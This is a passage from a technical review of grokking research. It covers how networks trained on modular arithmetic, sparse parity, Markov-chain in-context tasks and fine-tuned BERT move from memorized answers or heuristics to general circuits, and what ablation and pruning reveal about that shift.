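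This also helps explain why the change is so sudden. The circuit's score for an answer c depends only on a + b − c, so the right answer has the same lead on every question. The noise varies between questions, but as it shrinks, the model can start answering many of them correctly at around the same time.

Test loss is a little harder to explain than test accuracy, because a growing circuit should lower the loss gradually by making wrong answers less confident even before it makes them right. The noise must have hidden most of this improvement until cleanup.

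By the time cleanup began, the rest of the network could no longer answer the training questions well without the circuit, and the excluded loss had already stopped rising. The name "cleanup" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the network kept its memorized answers until this last phase. The remaining memorization helped little with the training questions but still interfered with new ones.

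The high excluded loss is also good evidence that training removed most of the memorized answers, since the network could not produce them without the circuit. In other networks, this removal is sometimes incomplete.

Weight decay drives the shift from memorized answers to the Fourier circuit, because the circuit can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup. A run without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise.

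The circuit need not develop from memorized answers. Networks trained on at least 60% of the questions generalized without a delay and also learned the Fourier algorithm. With less data, memorization comes first, but there is no evidence here that the circuit builds on it. In all five runs with the original set-up, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400, while the timing of the later phases varied.

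### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a reversible operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a method that works for any finite group.

The method uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For each candidate c, the network computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrix is then the identity. In modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), so each frequency corresponds to one representation.

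Chughtai and colleagues' main experiment used the 120 permutations of five objects. The network trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. It had an MLP with 128 neurons and no attention. The finished network used two representations. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation assigns each permutation a different 4 × 4 matrix.

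The network learned the sign representation at around epoch 250 and the standard one at around epoch 50,000. The sign can rule out only half of the possible answers, so the network learned a partial rule long before a general method. In the main experiment, the network kept the sign representation, but removing it from the final logits raised the loss only from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0006. Removing the standard representation raised the loss to 7.23, and removing both raised it to 7.60. By the end, the sign made the network more confident, but the network performed well without it. Some smaller networks learned the sign early and discarded it late in training, apparently to make room for a larger representation that generalized better.

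Chughtai and colleagues also tracked excluded and restricted loss in this network. They found the same phases of memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, though the phases partly overlapped. The restricted loss again began to fall before the network generalized. In another run, the test loss fell in two stages because the network learned different representations at different times. A general mechanism can therefore form in parts, and a single set of phase boundaries may not fit every part.

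They then tested seven groups with both MLPs and transformers, training four networks of each kind. Removing the key representations always raised the average loss substantially, to at least 5.95. Keeping only those representations lowered the average loss in both kinds of network for permutations of five objects. But it raised the transformers' average loss from 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.0212 for addition modulo 113, and from 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255 for addition modulo 118.

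The result for 113 differs from that of Nanda and colleagues, who used the same task and transformer design but found that keeping only the key frequencies improved their networks. A loss of 0.0212 is still small, but it suggests that the key set left out something useful, at least in some runs. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues selected frequencies with substantial output weights, whereas Chughtai and colleagues selected representations that correlated with the logits. One unusual network could also account for much of the increase, since the figures are averages over four networks.

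### Subtraction and multiplication

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that subtraction is not a simple extension of the addition algorithm, even though subtracting b modulo 113 is the same as adding 113 − b. They trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97, with 30% of the questions and a weight decay of 1. They then divided the logits into three parts: the contribution of the key frequencies, the contribution of all the other frequencies, and the residual left after subtracting both.

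| Parts of the logits kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies and residual | 5.4 | 21.9 |

In the addition network, as in Nanda and colleagues' results, the key frequencies were both necessary and sufficient, and the rest of the logits slightly hurt performance. In the subtraction network, the key frequencies were necessary but not sufficient. On their own they gave a loss of 0.71, which corresponds to a probability of about 49% on the right answer, compared with 1% for guessing. The full network's loss was about five million times lower.

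Most of the missing contribution was in the residual. Adding it to the key frequencies reduced the loss to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, while adding the other frequencies made little difference. Furuta and colleagues conclude that the subtraction network holds some useful information at all frequencies and even in the residual. Because the residual had such a large effect, part of the mechanism may also have a different mathematical form from the one they assumed. Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to keep track of which number came first, and Furuta and colleagues found marked asymmetries in the network's output weights and logits.

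The subtraction network answered unseen questions almost perfectly, yet it had a high restricted loss. This makes restricted loss a less reliable test of whether a general circuit has formed. At an earlier checkpoint, researchers might have mistaken the same high loss for evidence that the network still relied on memorized answers.

The frequencies used for multiplication are even harder to divide into key ones and the rest, because Furuta and colleagues' networks used them all about equally. The mechanism may still be compact. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if we relabel each non-zero number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it. A simple wave over the relabelled numbers can look like a mixture of many frequencies over the original ones.

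### A deep network at four checkpoints

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, looked for the transition in attention heads instead of frequencies. They trained a 48-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on half of the questions in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. They examined it after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

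They scored each head by replacing its output with the output it produces on a question with a different answer. If the original answer is 20 and the other is 35, the score is how much the swap raises the logit for 35 relative to the logit for 20.

At step 1,000, when the network had memorized its training answers, attention heads with high scores were scattered across all the layers. By step 10,000, the scores of many heads in the middle layers had fallen. At step 100,000, the high scores were concentrated in layers 0 to 15 and 32 to 47. Zhang and colleagues then made the network skip the heads in particular layers. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped heads in the early or late layers, but barely changed when they skipped those in layers 16 to 31.

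These results fit the account of a general circuit replacing a more diffuse memorizing mechanism. Because Zhang and colleagues scored the heads at each checkpoint, they could detect heads that mattered only early on. But the scores do not separate memorized answers from an early version of the general circuit, whereas excluded loss does in Nanda and colleagues' network. The evidence that the network can bypass the middle layers comes from the end of training, and without the same skipping experiment at step 1,000, it is hard to know whether the memorized answers ever needed those layers.

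The depth of the network makes this especially uncertain. One layer is enough for modular addition, so a 48-layer network has spare capacity from the start. Zhang and colleagues found a similar late rise in accuracy in a two-layer network, so grokking did not depend on the extra depth. But a two-layer network has no middle layers, so it cannot confirm that they are bypassed. It is also unclear how many layers the deeper network bypasses. The main experiment identifies layers 16 to 31 as dispensable, while an appendix describes roughly layers 4 to 44 as silent. Because the experiment skipped attention heads, the MLPs in those layers may still have contributed.

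### Key frequencies known only in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues could calculate excluded and restricted loss only after analysing the finished network. At epoch 5,000, an observer would not have known to remove frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Earlier runs would not have helped, because each run settled on different frequencies.

The researchers chose the frequencies after training because they matter in the final network, so removing them was bound to do damage at the end. But that choice did not determine how the damage would develop. The excluded loss could have stayed low until epoch 9,400 and then jumped at the same time as test accuracy. Instead, it rose over thousands of epochs before the jump, which is a real finding about training.

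Nanda and colleagues also describe a version that does not require knowing the key frequencies. At each checkpoint, they remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, calculate the excluded loss each time, and take the highest value. They report broadly similar curves. An observer could calculate this measure during training, but would still have to know that the network was going to use frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned by reverse-engineering a trained network.

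Furuta and colleagues tried to avoid ablation by measuring patterns in the weights. One of their measures is the proportion of frequencies whose coefficients are more than half the size of the largest one. Another is how far cosines dominate sines, or the reverse. Both need only the current weights, but the first responds to addition and the second to multiplication, so an observer needs to know which to watch. The measures also describe how the weights are organized without showing that performance depends on that organization.

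A more serious limitation is that the final key set omits any representation lost during training, such as the sign representation in some of Chughtai and colleagues' smaller networks. Restricted loss doesn't measure such a representation, and excluded loss doesn't separate it from memorization. A partial rule that generalizes somewhat would then look like part of the memorized solution.

None of these measures predicts when a network will generalize, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for doing so. Their measures show that a circuit is growing, but not how strong it must become to overcome the noise from memorized answers.

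## Why a small general subnetwork displaces a large memorizing one

In modular addition, weight decay favoured the Fourier circuit over memorized answers because the circuit needed smaller weights. Other researchers have tested this explanation by following individual neurons through training and by predicting when a network should fail to switch from memorization to a general circuit, or should switch back.

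### Parity of three hidden bits

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to discover from examples. Knowing one or two of these numbers gives no information about the product, because any unknown one can still flip it. Simple heuristics are therefore almost useless, and the network has to either find all three positions or store its training examples.

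Merrill and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds, using weight decay and a training set of 1,000 random examples. Each network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still near chance, and test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

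To find out which neurons a checkpoint's predictions depended on, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them from the bottom of the ranking. The active subnetwork is the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. They call the number of neurons in this group the "effective sparsity", although a lower number means a sparser network. This is a strict measure of effective size because the subnetwork has to reproduce the full network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

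When test accuracy jumped, the active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude. It ended up with six neurons in three of the networks and eight in the other two. Researchers could track the subnetwork's effective size during training, since measuring it requires neither test data nor knowledge of the finished network. In fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, however, effective size rises as the network learns to generalize.

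Merrill and colleagues then traced the final six or eight neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons' weights averaged about the same size as the other neurons' weights. They then grew rapidly while the other weights decayed. During this growth, the few neurons became able to reproduce the full network's test predictions on their own, and the other neurons together lost that ability. The results were similar with weaker weight decay and with four hidden bits instead of three.

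Weights can grow under weight decay because the penalty applies to the whole network, and a few strong neurons can have a smaller total penalty than many moderate ones. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, for example, eight neurons with a weight norm of 5 add 8 × 25 = 200, while 1,000 neurons with a norm of 1 add 1,000.

### How eight neurons compute parity

The final sizes offer a clue to what the surviving neurons do. Three numbers that can each be +1 or −1 form eight patterns, and a network can compute parity with one neuron for each pattern. The neuron for the pattern (s₁, s₂, s₃) computes

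h = max(0, s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 2)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the relevant inputs. If all three match the pattern, the weighted inputs add up to 3 and h is 1. If even one differs, they add up to at most 1 and h is 0. The neuron gives the other 37 inputs a weight of zero. The network then adds h to its output if s₁s₂s₃ is +1 and subtracts it if s₁s₂s₃ is −1. For the input (+1, −1, −1), only the matching neuron is active, and it contributes +1, which is the right answer.

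Merrill and colleagues also give a design with six neurons. Four of them each recognize one of the patterns whose product is +1. The other two lower the output, and each responds to two patterns whose product is −1 and one whose product is +1. This overlap doesn't cause errors, because the neuron that recognizes the positive pattern has ten times the output weight.

Since all five networks ended up with six or eight neurons, Merrill and colleagues suspect that they learned variants of these designs. That is plausible, but the sizes of five subnetworks are thin evidence for a particular algorithm. Nor is six the minimum. A network can also compute parity with four neurons, using only the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃:

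output = 1 + 2 max(0, X − 1) − max(0, X + 1) − max(0, −X − 1)

The output is −1, 1, −1 and 1 when X is −3, −1, 1 and 3, as parity requires. The constant 1 counts as a neuron. None of the networks appears to have found this solution, so training did not shrink the circuit as far as possible.

The eight-neuron design is also hard to classify as either a general circuit or a collection of narrow rules. Each neuron handles an eighth of the inputs, and together they form a lookup table with eight entries. The table generalizes because its entries depend only on the relevant positions and cover every combination. Under ablation, it would look like a set of accumulated heuristics. Removing a neuron would affect only its own eighth of the inputs, so the drops from removing neurons separately would sum to the drop from removing them together, and the additivity gap would be zero.

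### How separate are the two subnetworks?

Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between two largely distinct subnetworks, a dense one that dominates early and a sparse one that takes over. Some of this separation comes from their method, which defines the complement as everything outside the final subnetwork, so the two can't overlap. Comparing the final subnetwork with the one that was active during memorization would be more informative, but their sizes are so unequal that their Jaccard index has to be small. If 500 neurons were active early on and included all eight of the final ones, the index would still be only 8/500, or 0.016.

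The pruning method may also exaggerate the size of the early subnetwork. If the neuron ranked 900th is necessary, the method keeps all 899 neurons above it, including any that do nothing useful. Requiring identical predictions has a similar effect, because preserving a single close decision can require many weak neurons. The final figures are more trustworthy because they come from directly testing that six or eight neurons are enough.

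The complement's failure is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. Merrill and colleagues tested whether the complement agreed with the full network on the test set. Once the full network answers those questions correctly, neurons that hold only memorized training answers will disagree with it about half the time, so the complement would fail this test even if its memorized answers were intact. The shrinking weights are better evidence that the memorized answers faded.

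The weights of individual neurons support the separation more directly. The weights of the neurons that dominated when training accuracy first passed 98% grew slightly and then shrank, while those of the neurons in the final subnetwork became large only later. To find out whether memorization also depended on the final neurons, researchers would have to ablate them at an early checkpoint and test the model on the training examples.

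The early network may do more than memorize. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular division and addition. Before grokking, the division networks answered almost no unseen questions correctly, but the addition networks did better than chance. Their accuracy matched the share of test questions that had appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped. A network that has memorized 3 + 5 can answer 5 + 3 if it treats both orders alike, but this doesn't work for division, where swapping the numbers generally changes the answer. The addition networks thus used the fact that a + b = b + a before they had a general method for adding. This experiment doesn't show whether the dense subnetworks in the parity task also did more than memorize.

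### Logit size per unit of weight

Tracking the neurons shows which ones win, but not why training favours them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the deciding factor is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm, which measures the overall size of its weights. They call this the circuit's efficiency. The networks in their account minimize

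loss = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy is the error on the training data, ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a circuit answers every training question correctly, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy by making the answers more confident. But they require larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance, and a more efficient circuit settles at larger logits.

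Varma and colleagues set three conditions for grokking:

- A general circuit and a memorizing circuit can both do well on the training data, but only the general one does well on new data.
- The general circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

Varma and colleagues showed that these conditions are sufficient in a simulation that replaced the learned circuits with two fixed lookup tables: a general one that was right on all questions, and a memorizing one that was right on the training questions but confidently wrong on the test questions. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. Each table's strength was the product of two factors, which started at 0 and 1 for the memorizing table. To slow down the general table, they started its factors at 0 and 0.005. Each factor's updates are proportional to the other factor, so a product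 of two tiny factors barely changes at first.

The simulation produced grokking when all three conditions held. If the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. If the network learned both tables at the same speed, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

An efficient circuit may eliminate its rival or merely outweigh it. Doubling every weight in a simple network with κ layers multiplies its output by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that a circuit of strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P, where P is the norm it needs at strength 1. If the general circuit G and the memorizing circuit M use separate weights, the total penalty is proportional to

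w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

If κ is below 2, each increase in a circuit's strength adds more to the weight decay penalty than the last, so a mixture of the two circuits has the lowest penalty. With the simulation's values (κ = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2), the general circuit should end up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. If κ is above 2, each increase adds less than the last, so relying on a single circuit gives the lowest penalty. Memorized answers might therefore survive in weakened form or disappear completely, depending on κ.

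### The critical dataset size

A general circuit already gives the right answer to any new training example, so its efficiency shouldn't depend on the size of the dataset. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grows. With a handful of examples, memorization should be more efficient. Varma and colleagues call the point where the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

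The researchers tested this reasoning on addition modulo 113, using networks that each contained, as far as possible, only one kind of circuit. For memorizing circuits, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. For general circuits, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves in the Fourier algorithm. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, while the general ones did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the general ones. The critical dataset size therefore differs from run to run, even with the same task and architecture.

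### Making a network lose its general circuit

If this account is right, a network should lose its general circuit when researchers remove enough of its training data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on every possible addition question, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining questions fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The networks saw no new examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material.

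The switch between high and low test accuracy was sharp, and it happened at almost the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because a stronger penalty affects both circuits and does not change which is more efficient. Varma and colleagues also observed ungrokking on other tasks, and for most of them the switch again did not depend on weight decay.

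Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit should dominate, and test accuracy might settle at a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples and found at least six clear cases, including one run where test accuracy settled at 83%. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. A low number of clear cases is expected, since the two circuits have to be almost equally efficient and each seed shifts the balance. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it.

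The critical size also depends on a network's history. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalized still scored about 70% after further training on 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

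The efficiency of general circuits under weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour general circuits, much as weight decay does, but they did not test this.

Heuristics are a more serious difficulty for the theory, which assumes that no circuits fall between the slowly learned, efficient, general kind and the quickly learned, inefficient, memorizing kind. Varma and colleagues still count a lookup table that treats a + b and b + a alike as memorization. But a heuristic that gives the right answer for 95% of new examples needs extra weights only for the other 5%, so the total weight it needs grows slowly as the dataset expands. Weight decay might therefore leave the heuristic in place where it would have displaced a memorized table. In realistic tasks such as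 language modelling, Varma and colleagues expect many families of circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

### Structure as well as norm

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2025), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, argue that the pattern of connections a network uses explains grokking better than the size of its weights. They build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task well on their own. To find one, researchers train the full network, delete its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and train again.

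The main task was addition modulo 67. The dataset contained each pair of numbers in only one order, so a network could not answer test questions by swapping memorized pairs. Minegishi and colleagues extracted subnetworks, called "grokked tickets", after the full network had generalized. These subnetworks learned the training and test questions at almost the same time, while subnetworks extracted earlier did not generalize fully. The delay between learning the training questions and the test questions was shortest when they deleted 70% of the weights, and deleting 90% prevented generalization.

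They also ran two kinds of control. In one, they scaled down a full network's initial weights to match the ticket's norm, and it still generalized much more slowly than the ticket. In the other, they pruned the same proportion of weights before training, using several standard methods, and these networks did worse than the unpruned one. The ticket's advantage therefore depended on which connections remained.

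This result doesn't contradict Varma and colleagues, because efficiency is about how much norm a circuit needs to produce a given logit, while the controls matched only the total norm at the start of training. The ticket may learn quickly because its connections make an efficient circuit easier to reach. Those connections also come from a network that had already solved the task, so the ticket starts with some information about the solution.

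Minegishi and colleagues also compared which weights were largest at checkpoints 2,000 epochs apart. This set changed fastest when test accuracy was rising fastest. The largest weights from early in training could therefore be a poor guide to what the network relied on after test accuracy rose.

Another experiment comes closer to ablation. Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training data and trained only which weights to keep. The algorithm scores each weight, adjusts the scores to reduce the training error and deletes the lowest-scoring weights. The table shows average test accuracy with this method, with weight decay and with both.

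| Epochs after memorization | Weight decay | Deletion only | Deletion and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Deleting weights was enough to make a memorizing network answer most unseen questions correctly. A general circuit may already have been forming alongside memorization, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, in which case deletion revealed it. But the algorithm searched for a useful combination of weights for 2,000 epochs, and similar searches can find working subnetworks even in networks with random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the circuit existed before the search began.

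### When memorization comes first

A general circuit can displace memorized answers only if the network memorizes first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how the order of memorization and generalization depends on the size of a two-layer transformer. They timed memorization by training on random labels that took as many bits to store as the answers in the real training set. They timed generalization by training on modular division until accuracy on unseen questions reached 99%.

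Small models generalized without a delay, while larger ones memorized first. A lack of storage does not fully explain this difference, because Song and Ye found that models with more than the estimated capacity needed to memorize the training answers could still generalize immediately. For division modulo 113 with half the questions as training data, storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits. They estimate that their models can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough.

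As the models grew, the time they took to memorize fell more steeply than the time to generalize. Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the size where the two times were equal. Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The observed sizes were typically about 32% smaller than predicted, so the crossing point predicts the order of the tasks better than the exact sizes.

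Larger moduli have more training questions, so they take longer to memorize. Song and Ye extrapolated from their measurements and predicted that no model of any size would consistently show grokking above a modulus of about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, all within the estimate's uncertainty range of 149 to 193. They found none at 193, 197 or 199. The networks learning division may also have been memorizing, so their generalization times do not isolate the general circuit.

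Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the effects of several training settings on small MLPs that learned modular addition or division. The best-fitting formula for the number of steps before generalization was

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D the fraction of questions in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data makes generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T among the 297 runs that generalized.

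It can describe how quickly networks generalize only above the critical dataset size, because it gives a finite time for any amount of data, whereas Varma and colleagues' theory implies that networks with too little data never generalize. Kataria used at least 30% of the questions for training, well above the 12 to 16% in the semi-grokking experiment. More data may not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites parity experiments in which networks generalized from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one within the training budget.

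The results don't support the sharp boundary that Kataria also proposes, a weight decay of about 1 below which memorization is stable. Of the 192 runs with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, at most 28 diverged and at most 59 failed to generalize, so at least 105 generalized. Some of the failures may have needed more than the 150,000 steps allowed, which would fit Varma and colleagues' finding that weight decay has little effect on which circuit eventually dominates.

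### Competition in in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to infer a pattern from the current input and use it without changing any weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied it in two-layer transformers that predicted the next item in a sequence, where each item was one of ten states. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next state given the current one. The training data used K different chains.

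A network can solve this task with a simple frequency rule, predicting each state according to how often it has appeared so far. Counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state gives better predictions and works for any chain. The network can also identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Recall predicts well from a shorter stretch of the sequence than counting does, but it fails on new chains.

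Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the information passed along one connection at a time with its average over a batch of sequences. The network counted transitions with an induction head. To identify a memorized chain, it averaged information about neighbouring states over the whole sequence. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

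All the networks started with the frequency rule, and the number of chains determined what they learned next.

| Number of training chains | What the network learned next |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorized the chains and did not learn to count transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned to count transitions, then memorized the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It learned to count transitions and should continue to do so |

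The threshold at 94 chains depends on which circuit forms faster. With more chains, memorization takes longer, but forming an induction head takes about the same time. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, so it receives larger weight updates and the other circuit receives smaller ones. At 94 chains, some random seeds produced an induction head quickly and others produced none during the run.

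Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each solution. When they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorization easier by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. These interventions are stronger causal evidence than Song and Ye's correlation, although the second also meant that the network no longer had to identify the chain.

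Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes later, the reverse of grokking, even though the training chains stay the same. In modular addition, both mechanisms can fit the training data almost perfectly, so weight decay can determine which one prevails. Here, memorization achieves a lower training loss, and further training favours it as long as the network can store the chains. The upper threshold is less certain because it is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues estimated it at about 7,000 from the duration of the general phase and about 5,000 from the share of chains that networks memorized.

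The competing circuits, the induction head and the later memorizing circuit, both use the first attention layer to pass on the previous state. When the network switches to memorization, the first layer keeps this role, but the second attention layer goes from finding matches to averaging over the sequence. Ablating the first layer would probably do serious damage both before and after the switch, so that test alone might not reveal the change in mechanism.

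*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether grokking involves a new mechanism. In its experiments on transformers with shared parameters, grokked and non-grokked models followed the same reasoning paths. On this account, grokking only brings memorized facts into circuits that have already formed. The disagreement may be partly due to the different tasks. Memorized sums are unnecessary once a network can add, but a network still has to store arbitrary facts to reason about them.

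## Fine-tuned BERT: general behaviour built on top of heuristic attention heads

In modular addition and sparse parity, a compact general circuit replaced a mechanism that stored training answers. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for a similar replacement in the language model BERT, but found that BERT still used the attention heads they associate with simple heuristics after it began to generalize. Removing some of these heads destroyed much of its ability to generalize.

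BERT learns in two stages. During pretraining, it fills in missing words in a large body of text. During fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller labelled dataset, with a classifier added on top. Bhaskar and colleagues used two fine-tuning datasets, MNLI and QQP. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. QQP has about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and the model must decide whether the two questions mean the same thing.

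### Word overlap and the tests that expose it

A model can do well on both tasks with a simple heuristic, answering "entailment" or "same meaning" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 examples in the MNLI training data support this overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to treat a missing negation as a sign of contradiction and otherwise rely on overlap.

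McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset to expose this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words.

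HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. On the misleading pairs, guessing would score about 50%, while following the heuristic would score 0% because it always gives "entailment". A score near zero is therefore evidence that the model consistently follows a wrong rule. A score of 33%, though worse than guessing, means that the model overrides the rule on a third of the pairs. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested scored 0% on pairs with the subject and object swapped.

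Bhaskar and colleagues concentrated on four kinds of misleading pair, the ones on which their fine-tuned model generalized best.

| Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| SO-Swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. |
| Prep | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. |
| Embed-If | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |
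| Embed-Verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. |

For the question task, Bhaskar and colleagues used PAWS, a dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created by swapping words and translating sentences into another language and back. One of its pairs is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier datasets scored below 40% on PAWS. Bhaskar and colleagues tested only the 8,696 Quora pairs that differ in meaning, because the overlap heuristic classifies the others correctly.

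### Late gains from rare counterexamples

Fine-tuned models can keep improving on these tests after they stop improving on ordinary ones. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Their BERT models averaged 62.5% on all of HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work with less fine-tuning. The gain on PAWS was smaller, from 33.5% to 36.1%.

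The delay resembles grokking, but Tu and colleagues traced it to rare training examples. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. That is about one pair in 540, so only about one in 17 batches of 32 would contain such a pair. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the highest overlap, up to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models fell to near-random accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

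In grokking on modular addition, the network has already fitted its training data when test accuracy jumps. During BERT's fine-tuning, the training loss on high-overlap non-entailment pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, so these pairs were still moving the weights away from the heuristic while HANS accuracy rose. A few hundred counterexamples were apparently enough to cause this late learning. Pretraining also mattered, as a randomly initialized BERT model trained only on MNLI scored 49.9% on HANS.

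Fine-tuning runs that share the same data and pretrained weights can generalize very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI for three epochs, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On examples that swap the subject and object, however, their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

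*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that generalized and those that followed the heuristic lie in separate basins of the loss. Weights between the two groups fit the data less well than the weights in either group, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to move a model from one basin to the other. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether a single fine-tuned model might contain both kinds of solution as different subnetworks.

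### Pruning one model with 12 random seeds

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs, or 61,360 steps, and then froze its weights. They gave each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the component's output, and a value of 0 applies mean ablation, using averages from the training data. Gradient descent adjusted the mask values to reduce

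KL(full model, subnetwork) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

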